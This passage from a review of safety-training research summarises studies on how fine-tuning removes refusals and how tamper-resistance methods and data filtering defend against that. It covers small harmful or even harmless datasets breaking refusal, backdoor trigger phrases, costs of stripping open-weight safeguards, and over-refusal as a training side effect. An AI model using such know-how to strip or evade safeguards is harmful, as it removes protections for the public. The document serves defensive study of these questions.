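Two later papers give further reasons, both involving gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once an answer opens with a refusal, the base model already tends to continue it as one, so SFT and DPO have little left to teach at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the imbalance to early tokens influencing every later prediction, which gives the weights behind them more of the training signal. Both accounts describe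 a tendency of ordinary training and leave open whether different examples could train the later positions too.

The problem also appears in a model released after 2024. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the more deeply trained models, refused less than a quarter of requests once an answer contained 100 harmful tokens.

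### By direction: one control for refusal

A model's activations at a given layer define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in this space largely controlled refusal in each of the chat models tested. Suppressing activity along that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones.

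This fits the rank-1 LoRA results, in which a very small adapter was enough to train refusal. One would also expect it if safety training mainly connects two things the model can already do.

According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model that answers a harmful request may therefore still represent it internally as harmful.

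*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, some made on safety grounds and others because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, with additional features that shape the style.

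A single direction therefore describes well how to turn refusal up or down, but it doesn't fully explain what makes a model refuse. If training mostly turns up this common core, that would also help explain why training so often causes over-refusal.

### By layer: a location that moves

If refusal depended on a particular group of layers, developers could protect it by keeping those layers fixed during later training. Lee and colleagues tested this idea on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families.

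The researchers first trained each model on 100 harmful examples, after which it refused almost nothing. To find where refusal could be restored, they ran the damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, at every token. Doing this at an early layer had little effect, but at a certain depth refusal suddenly returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this happened about halfway up.

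The damaged models could still largely tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the link between that distinction and refusal had weakened more. The classifier trained on each original model scored between 0.75 and 0.995 on the damaged version. However, the scores it gave to prompts had often shifted as a whole, so the old cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" no longer worked.

The researchers then froze every layer up to the depth where refusal had returned and repeated the harmful training. The original models refused at least 91% of a set of harmful requests. After training with the layers frozen, they refused at most 3%, hardly better than with no protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusal could be restored had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

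An earlier defence froze a band of middle layers and worked well against ordinary training data. But after training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19% in the four models for which its developers had published a band. Freezing that band was not clearly better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

Freezing the layers up to the restoration depth did reduce the share of answers that a safety classifier rated unsafe. In OLMo-2-13B, that share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many answers from the partly frozen models no longer contained a standard refusal but still included a legal or ethical warning, so counting only refusals exaggerates the loss of safety.

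Freezing the lower layers also protected Llama-3.1-8B when there was very little harmful data. The model kept refusing after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, it still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% of the dataset was harmful, it refused at most 14% of those requests. Freezing layers could therefore help a company whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it isn't reliable when someone chooses the data deliberately.

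The experiment shows that restoring a behaviour at one place in the model doesn't prove that the behaviour resides there. Training can break the link between recognition and refusal at several depths. CASAL, by comparison, trained abstention by adjusting part of one layer. One layer may therefore be enough to introduce a behaviour, though other layers may also be able to change it.

### Training refusal to go deeper

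If refusals sit at the start of answers because the training examples put them there, different examples should move them. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which an answer begins badly and then turns into a refusal. Each consisted of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss on such an example is

loss = −log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

The model is given the first k tokens of the harmful answer but is trained to produce only the refusal that follows. In half of the examples k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The text in those examples changes course mid-sentence, in a way that neither a human writer nor a well-trained model would be likely to produce.

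The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. The share of harmful continuations after five harmful tokens fell from 42% to 3%, and after 40 tokens from 57% to 5%. The model also resisted other attacks better, and the success rate of one automated attack fell from 66% to 19% on one test set and from 37% to 18% on another. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, though this test doesn't measure over-refusal.

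This depth took very little computing. The run went through the 256 safety examples ten times, with four ordinary examples for each safety example, for a total of 12,800 examples. If they averaged 400 tokens, the run would take about nine minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier and cost about 30 cents. A developer also needs the harmful answers, which the researchers got from a version of the model that no longer refused.

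The effect weakens as the harmful text runs further into the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained with this method on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused between 47% and 61% of the requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused about 1% at most. Across models, the average refusal rate was about 40%. They conclude that such training only moves the point of failure to later in the answer. That is a little harsh if training covered only the first 100 tokens, as in the original recipe, because the model still refused about half the time at five times that depth.

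Zhang and colleagues' own method doesn't change the weights. Chat models use a fixed marker to show where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training teaches them to decide right after it whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker at intervals while the model was writing and read the activations there with a linear classifier. In most models, the classifier identified harmful text with more than 99.5% accuracy. Using the classifier, the models stopped nearly all harmful answers, even after as many as 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped harmless ones. So the model's activations contain a clear signal of harm deep into an answer, even when the model doesn't act on it.

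Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the ordinary DPO loss and changed the order of the pairs. They started from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed. To estimate how hard a pair was, they compared the model's own answer with the safe and the unsafe answer:

score = similarity(own answer, safe answer) − similarity(own answer, unsafe answer)

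A high score means the model already answers much like the safe example, so the pair is easy. Training went from easy to hard pairs in three stages. At the end of each stage, the current model became the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting training can affect it again.

To measure depth, the researchers calculated how much less likely training had made each token of an unsafe answer:

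suppression at position t = log π_before(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_after(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Between positions 20 and 100, the mean was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. With natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after the staged version.

The 27-fold drop from ordinary DPO that far into an answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training affects only the opening words. The staged version also roughly tripled suppression over the whole answer, about the same factor as at positions 20 to 100, so it strengthened the effect throughout rather than shifting it towards later words.

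Averaged over the three models, harmful answers to new requests fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9% with the staged version, and the success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero. A simpler version that introduced hard pairs gradually but kept one reference model achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points of improvement on new requests, so much of the benefit seems to come from the order of the pairs.

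The method needs no more training steps than ordinary DPO, and every run fitted on one workstation GPU. With only 75% of the pairs, two of the models matched ordinary DPO trained on the full set. The method does require generating one answer per prompt and sorting the pairs. Cleaning the data was probably more work, since Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check about 93,000 public preference pairs. In one of the two source datasets, 82% of the answers marked as better were unsafe. The staged method brought only small gains for models that still had their original safety training, since they already gave few harmful answers.

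### Whether written-out reasoning adds depth

A reasoning model writes hundreds of words before it answers, so it has time to correct a bad start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) looked for signs of this in four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A linear classifier using the activations at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The first word itself was a poor predictor of refusal.

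An early prediction is fine if the request is clear-cut, so a better test was whether later reasoning changed the outcome. The researchers kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning and generated the rest several times, and the outcomes almost always agreed. Some reasoning wavered between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the final answer.

They also compared each model's answers with reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome changed for 3% to 30% of prompts. Three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more often, so none became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

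Safety training with written reasoning mostly moved models along the same trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal. In Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 cut harmful compliance on a difficult test from 87% to 41% but raised over-refusal from 6% to 46%. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had the opposite effect, raising harmful compliance from 27% to 72%. These results are compatible with Si and colleagues' finding that explanations before refusals can reduce over-refusal, because training on explanations can improve the decision a model reaches even if the model doesn't revise that decision as it writes.

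Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made use of the early decision in *ShallowDefend*. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. In one version, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right word, which was easy to check because they knew in advance which training conversations were harmful.

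The tests used long conversations in which a harmful aim emerges gradually. The share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3-8B, and the gains extended to kinds of attack not seen in training. Prompting the models to use this format without training them raised the shares to only 66% and 72%. Training also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 10% to 20% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Qwen.

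Most of the change, measured by KL divergence, was in the short assessment and decision at the start of the answer. This is a shallow change by the standard of Qi and colleagues, but it protected long conversations and carried over to new attacks. A change near the start of an answer can work well if the model makes a good decision there and the rest of the answer reliably follows it.

### Which senses of "shallow" hold up

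Refusal training is shallow in that it adds little to what a base model can do. In several models, its effect is also concentrated in the first few words of an answer, but this reflects the usual training examples. Training on 256 unusual examples changed this with almost no extra computing, so a change that takes little training need not be confined to the opening of an answer.

There is no good evidence that refusal sits in a thin set of layers. Researchers can restore it from the middle of the network, but the point where this works moves when they freeze the layers below it. Refusal is simple to control, since a single direction is enough, but that doesn't mean it is stored in one place.

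Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusal. Nobody has published comparable measurements by position in the response for abstention or sycophancy. The opening words may matter less when the error is a wrong date in the middle of a biography.

None of these senses is enough to predict how easily later training will remove a behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained both the original model and the one they had taught to recover from bad starts on 100 harmful examples. The second model kept more of its refusals than the original, but it still gave harmful answers to 55% of requests.

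## How later fine-tuning weakens the behaviour and what restores it

A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own data can weaken the model's existing refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model of that time, answer nearly any harmful request. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten are still enough for newer open models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that harmless data weakens refusal, which gives well-meaning users more reason to worry.

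### Loss through harmless training

The harmless data came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass of fine-tuning on it, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of 330 harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat did so for 16.1%, up from 0.3%. Dolly, a similar collection, had a slightly smaller effect. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most.

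Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether cheaply trained refusals survive this. They gave two chat models extra refusal training with either 256 or 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows attack success rates on the same 330 requests:

| Extra refusal examples | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
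|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The models with 256 extra examples had a perfect score before the harmless training, but afterwards they were less safe than the models with none. The same happened when the harmless examples came from Dolly. Using 10,000 extra examples made refusal somewhat more durable, but a test before the harmless training could not have shown this difference.

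These numbers come from full fine-tuning, which also did a lot of other damage. On the MMLU knowledge test, the Llama model without extra refusals fell from 69% to 55% after 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 it scored 28%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Few companies would release such a model, so LoRA is a more realistic case. After 5,000 harmless examples with LoRA, the same model still scored 65% on MMLU, but its attack success rate had risen from 6% to 45%. A company that checked only general ability would have missed this. Qwen held up much better under LoRA, with an attack success rate of 9%.

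Removing suspicious examples from the harmless data isn't a reliable fix either. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, by two measures, and attack success on Llama still exceeded 50%.

### Why a small dataset can undo a larger one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this fragility using data compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token that the program gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Training a model therefore means finding a short code for its training data. The code has limited capacity, so it favours whatever makes up most of the data.

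Suppose the data consists of a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller safety set D₂ and a still smaller later set D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well. The main theorem compares how fast this happens:

rate of decline on D₂ ≈ constant × ( |D₁| / |D₂| ) × rate of decline on D₁

For example, suppose there are a million pretraining examples, 1,000 safety examples and 100 later ones. The later set is a tenth the size of the safety set but only a ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining set, so the theorem predicts that the model's fit to the safety data declines about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 130 times as many pretraining tokens as post-training tokens. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring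 (the smaller dataset) much further than the stiff one.

In one experiment, they trained models to continue film reviews positively, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them to continue reviews negatively. Models with more positive training were better at positive continuations at first, but they lost the behaviour faster and ended up worse at it. Larger models and models with more pretraining also lost it faster. The results from Guo and colleagues agree only in part, because refusal trained on 10,000 examples lasted better than refusal trained on 256.

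The theory treats all the data as one pool, so it ignores the order of the examples, how often the model trains on them and the learning rate, all of which matter in practice. In the experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, higher learning rates generally did more damage. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and share the same kind of statistical distribution, so it doesn't account for ten answers to harmful requests doing more harm than ten cake recipes. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework to individual examples, which at least allows their effects to differ.

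Models in the film-review experiment also reversed just as quickly when they were trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so the effect isn't specific to safety. A few recent examples may be able to outweigh many earlier ones in fine-tuning generally.

Guo and colleagues suggest instead that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer reliably connects them to a refusal. When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the scores of refusing words still rose towards the output, but those of complying words rose more. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. Because a fixed phrase adds no information about which requests are harmful, the models must have kept much of that knowledge.

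They place the broken connection in the last layers. Their main measure is sharpness, or how strongly a small change in the weights can alter the probability of the target answer. After harmless training, sharpness rose elevenfold for refusals in part of the final layer, but only by a fifth for answers to science questions. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing words. This is weak evidence for the location, because activations that late almost determine the next word, whatever went wrong earlier. Lee and colleagues, who damaged the same Llama model with harmful data, could restore refusal from about halfway up the model's layers.

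### Protecting refusal during task training

Adding some refusals to the company's own data can give partial protection. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this with safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, still four times the original rate, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, argue that it matters more which examples one adds. If a model already refuses a request, another example of refusing it teaches very little. Their method looks for requests that the model currently handles badly:

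1. Record the model's activations for 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and average each group at every layer.
2. Score any answer by how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful one, using cosine similarity and averaging over the layers.
3. Have the model answer every harmful request in a public safety dataset.
4. Rank the requests by the difference

priority = score(safe answer in the dataset) − score(model's own answer)

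The highest-ranked examples go into the task data. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which comes to between about 70 and 100 per task. BeaverTails and Aegis are the two safety datasets, and the table gives average attack success rates:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
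|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With chosen BeaverTails examples | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With chosen Aegis examples | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails was much worse than adding nothing, which the researchers attribute to noisy data. The choice of dataset therefore mattered at least as much as the method. The comparison with random selection also overstates DataRx's advantage, because DataRx considers only examples that refuse a harmful request. A simpler method that also keeps only such refusals, and balances them by topic, reached 6.0% on Llama and 5.7% on Qwen with Aegis. With BeaverTails, it reached 27.9% on Llama and 22.7% on Qwen, so DataRx's ranking helps most when the dataset is poor.

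Attack success rates differed widely between tasks. With chosen Aegis examples, Llama's rate was about 1% after five of the tasks, but 11% after translation and 15% after coding. A company that trains a coding assistant can therefore expect less protection than the average across tasks.

Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by less than about two points, though some of these figures look unreliable. For both Llama and Qwen, the accuracy after DataRx is identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks, whether the safety examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The effect on accuracy is still likely to be small, because other ways of selecting the same number of safety examples also changed it little. A clearer drawback of the safety examples was over-refusal, which generally rose as attack success fell.

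Keeping the learning rate low is another simple precaution. Raising it tenfold substantially increased the damage to refusal on most tasks, but it also tended to improve task accuracy, so a company that chooses its settings by task accuracy alone will tend to choose less safe ones.

### Repair with a single example

If refusal has already gone, it can take remarkably little to bring it back. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned chat models on harmful data and then trained them on one safety example, repeated ten times. It was a general question about getting past security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. These are the attack success rates when the harmful data consisted of 500 examples:

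| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 99.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 99.1% | 10.3% |

Mistral and Qwen still answered some harmful requests after the repair, though fewer than they had originally. The repair also worked after harmless training. Training Llama to summarise dialogues had raised its attack success rate to 30.9%, and the single example lowered it to zero without changing the quality of the summaries. For Llama-2-7B, the repair took just over a minute of GPU time.

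A selection procedure chose the example from a set of 256. The aim was to bring the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's without changing its answers on the task. On Llama-2-7B, attack success fell to zero with either of two general refusals and to 0.3% with a third, but was 16.4% with a refusal about malware and 15.2% with one about investment advice.

The explanation rests on the gradient, which for each weight matrix is itself a matrix. One can write it as a sum of simple parts:

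gradient = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each product uᵢvᵢᵀ is one direction of change, and σᵢ is its size, with the largest first. For the single refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest directions accounted for 92% of the sum of σᵢ². The directions also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set (a score of 0.88 out of 1) and were nearly opposite to those from harmful examples. On this account, one refusal is enough because almost any general refusal pushes the weights the same way. The researchers also prove that the number of training steps needed depends on the number of important directions and not on the size of the model, though the proof assumes that there are few such directions.

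The 92% figure is less informative than it looks, because the gradient from one text can't have more parts than the text has tokens. This text is so short that a few parts would dominate whatever it was about. The overlap with other refusals is better evidence, and the most convincing evidence is behavioural: refusals from three other datasets and from four other models repaired the damage almost equally well. This result also fits the account by Guo and colleagues, in which the model still recognises harmful requests and only has to reconnect them to refusing.

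Other methods repair a model without training it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

### Whether the repair transfers and lasts

The repair transfers to new topics. Zhang, He and colleagues tested it on hundreds of harmful requests that were not in the candidate set, on subjects far beyond computer security. It also worked when the harmful training had included a hidden trigger phrase meant to switch refusal off. These tests did not cover ordinary jailbreaks, such as role-play or disguised requests.

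Over-refusal is a bigger gap in the testing. The researchers checked that the repaired models could still write database queries, solve mathematics problems and answer general questions, but none of those tests focuses on harmless requests that sound harmful. Training on one stock refusal ten times could easily make a model overcautious, as Kim and Kim's experiments with repeated openings suggest. One refusal printed in the paper ends with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost word for word how the training example ends.

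The researchers also did not fine-tune the repaired models again to see whether refusal lasted. The closest evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, whose repaired model became misaligned again after a second round of training on risky financial advice, once the answers were matched for length. A company should therefore repair a model after it finishes fine-tuning, and again after any later fine-tuning.

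### Installing, losing and restoring refusal

The table compares the number of examples needed for each step:

| Step | Study | Starting point | Examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing | Lu and colleagues | Base LLaMA-7B | 1,000 refusals, with 20,000 ordinary instructions | 3% afterwards |
| Adding to existing refusals | Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B chat model | 256 refusals | 6.2% to 0% |
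| Losing | Guo and colleagues | The model with 256 extra refusals | 100 harmless | 0% to 85.7% |
| Losing | Zhang, He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B chat model | 500 harmful | 1.5% to 98.5% |
| Restoring | Guo and colleagues | The model after 100 harmless examples | 10 refusals | 85.7% to 0% |
| Restoring | Zhang, He and colleagues | The model after 500 harmful examples | 1 refusal | 98.5% to 0.0% |

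Guo and colleagues also needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusal after 5,000 harmless ones.

The studies differ too much for exact ratios. Lu and colleagues used an older model and different test requests. The other two studies tested the same Llama model on the same 330 requests, but reported attack success rates of 6.2% and 1.5% before any further training, probably in part because they used different judges. The example counts also aren't directly comparable. The single refusal was repeated ten times in training, while the harmless examples were repeated five times with full fine-tuning, which does more damage than LoRA. The 500 harmful examples are not a minimum, since 100 had almost the same effect.

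Even so, restoring refusal clearly takes far fewer examples than installing it in a base model. The restored models had all been through their developers' safety training, which uses much more data, and they evidently kept most of what they learned. The comparison is weaker evidence about models whose only safety training was a few hundred examples. Testing whether those recover as easily would require training refusal into a base model with a few hundred examples, weakening it with ordinary data and then trying the same repair.

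### Durability of abstention and sycophancy training

Abstention can also fade during later training. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a factual question set, and the model became much less likely to say that it didn't know. About 60 training steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of this behaviour. A classifier trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. As with refusal, the model seems to still represent the distinction but no longer use it when answering.

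Restoring good judgement about when to abstain was harder. The researchers measured

gap = abstention rate on unanswerable questions − abstention rate on answerable questions

After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the average gap over five tests was 31 points. SFT on 5,000 "I don't know" examples raised it only to 33 and lowered accuracy on the new task from 30.7% to 27.1%. Mixing such examples into the task data from the start, the approach that DataRx uses for refusal, reduced the gap to 6 points. That model abstained almost as often on questions it should have answered as on questions it should not have.

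Shi and colleagues' method raised the gap to 43 points and kept task accuracy at 30.3%. It uses 256 examples to find the neurons that matter for abstention but not for the task. It resets those neurons to their original values, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. The process took about four minutes but requires a copy of the original model.

This experiment tested the honesty that a developer had built into a chat model, so it doesn't show how long the gains from CASAL or factuality training would last. Later preference training could plausibly reduce those gains, since ordinary DPO often raised hallucination rates in tests by Chaduvula and colleagues.

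It is even less certain whether training against sycophancy survives later fine-tuning, because the results for consistency training and for the synthetic true/false questions come from models tested straight after that training. Azarbal and colleagues made a model more sycophantic by training it on data in which users' answers were always right. A company's data could easily have the same pattern, for instance if it consists of conversations in which employees ask an assistant to check figures that are already correct.

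## Open-weight models: making safeguards harder to remove

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use can retest it afterwards and restore any lost refusals, sometimes with a single example. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people who want to remove the refusals and so have no reason to restore them.

### What changes when the weights are public

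Besides training, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, reject harmful data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these controls fail for open-weight models because users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and the developer can't see what they do with their copies.

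The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively sycophantic. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. By the time of the review by Casper and colleagues, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. A similar flaw would stay in every copy whose owner didn't replace it.

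Removing a safeguard takes skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. A defence therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share the altered model.

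Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal require more training and data. Tamper resistance measures how much later training a safeguard withstands.

### Training against simulated attacks

One way to build tamper resistance is to attack the model repeatedly during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method of this kind called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance:

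1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or training that suppresses dangerous knowledge.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps on data meant to remove the safeguard.
3. Measure how well the safeguard works in the attacked copy.
4. Adjust the original model so that the safeguard would have held up better.
5. Repeat with different attacks.

The quantity to minimise is

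λ₁ × average over attacks of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after an attack. L_safe is high when the safeguard has failed, and L_keep is high when the model has lost its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two losses. TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so it can apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original. This avoids calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps, which would take a great deal of computation.

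The choice of L_safe matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues found that making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next token in dangerous text worked better than the obvious choice of making the attacker's training loss as high as possible. With the obvious choice, the model learned to produce a huge loss for the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack succeeded as usual. With the better one, the uncertainty eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack.

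They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about biology that stand in for knowledge useful for biological weapons. They then ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier method for making a model forget a subject:

| | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions, before attacks | 70.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| Biosecurity questions, after attacks | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
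| Other subjects, before attacks | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 25%. The attacks brought back most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by almost 13 points, and by about 11 on average across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and against learning rates that differed from those in the simulations.

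The results for refusal were much weaker, and TAR gave it little practical protection. On average across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR model (the paper's text gives 61.7%). The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Other developers have tried different forms of adversarial training, specialised loss functions and adding noise to the activations. Their papers often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last for several hundred training steps when other researchers test them, and those that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

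### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to supply that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about potentially dangerous biology.

Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and pass at this stage, which takes almost no compute. A small classifier then checks the rest to separate dangerous subjects from ordinary biology. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document caught by the blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

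Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s and would cost just under $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 30,000 times the cost of the 18-cent DPO run on 2,000 pairs, but the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer can't add it to a finished model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the dangerous subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training defences, and they showed no loss of ability on unrelated tests. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

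10,000 steps is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at the same price. At that rate, the 500 steps used in most of the TAR tests would cost about $3.50. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training data may be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset used in the attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, and if someone published a suitable dataset, other attackers would not need to make their own.

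Filtering also fails if the attacker can put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts with the questions. A model with a search tool could find some of this information itself, but its user could also find it by searching.

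The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subjects. This gave no clear benefit over filtering. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because the false documents taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

These models were not competitive with others of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice questions or close variants. O'Brien and colleagues removed many questions that a model could answer without any knowledge of biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. Their results are good evidence that filtering can keep factual knowledge out of a small model, but they don't show what a filtered frontier model could work out from the science left in its training data.

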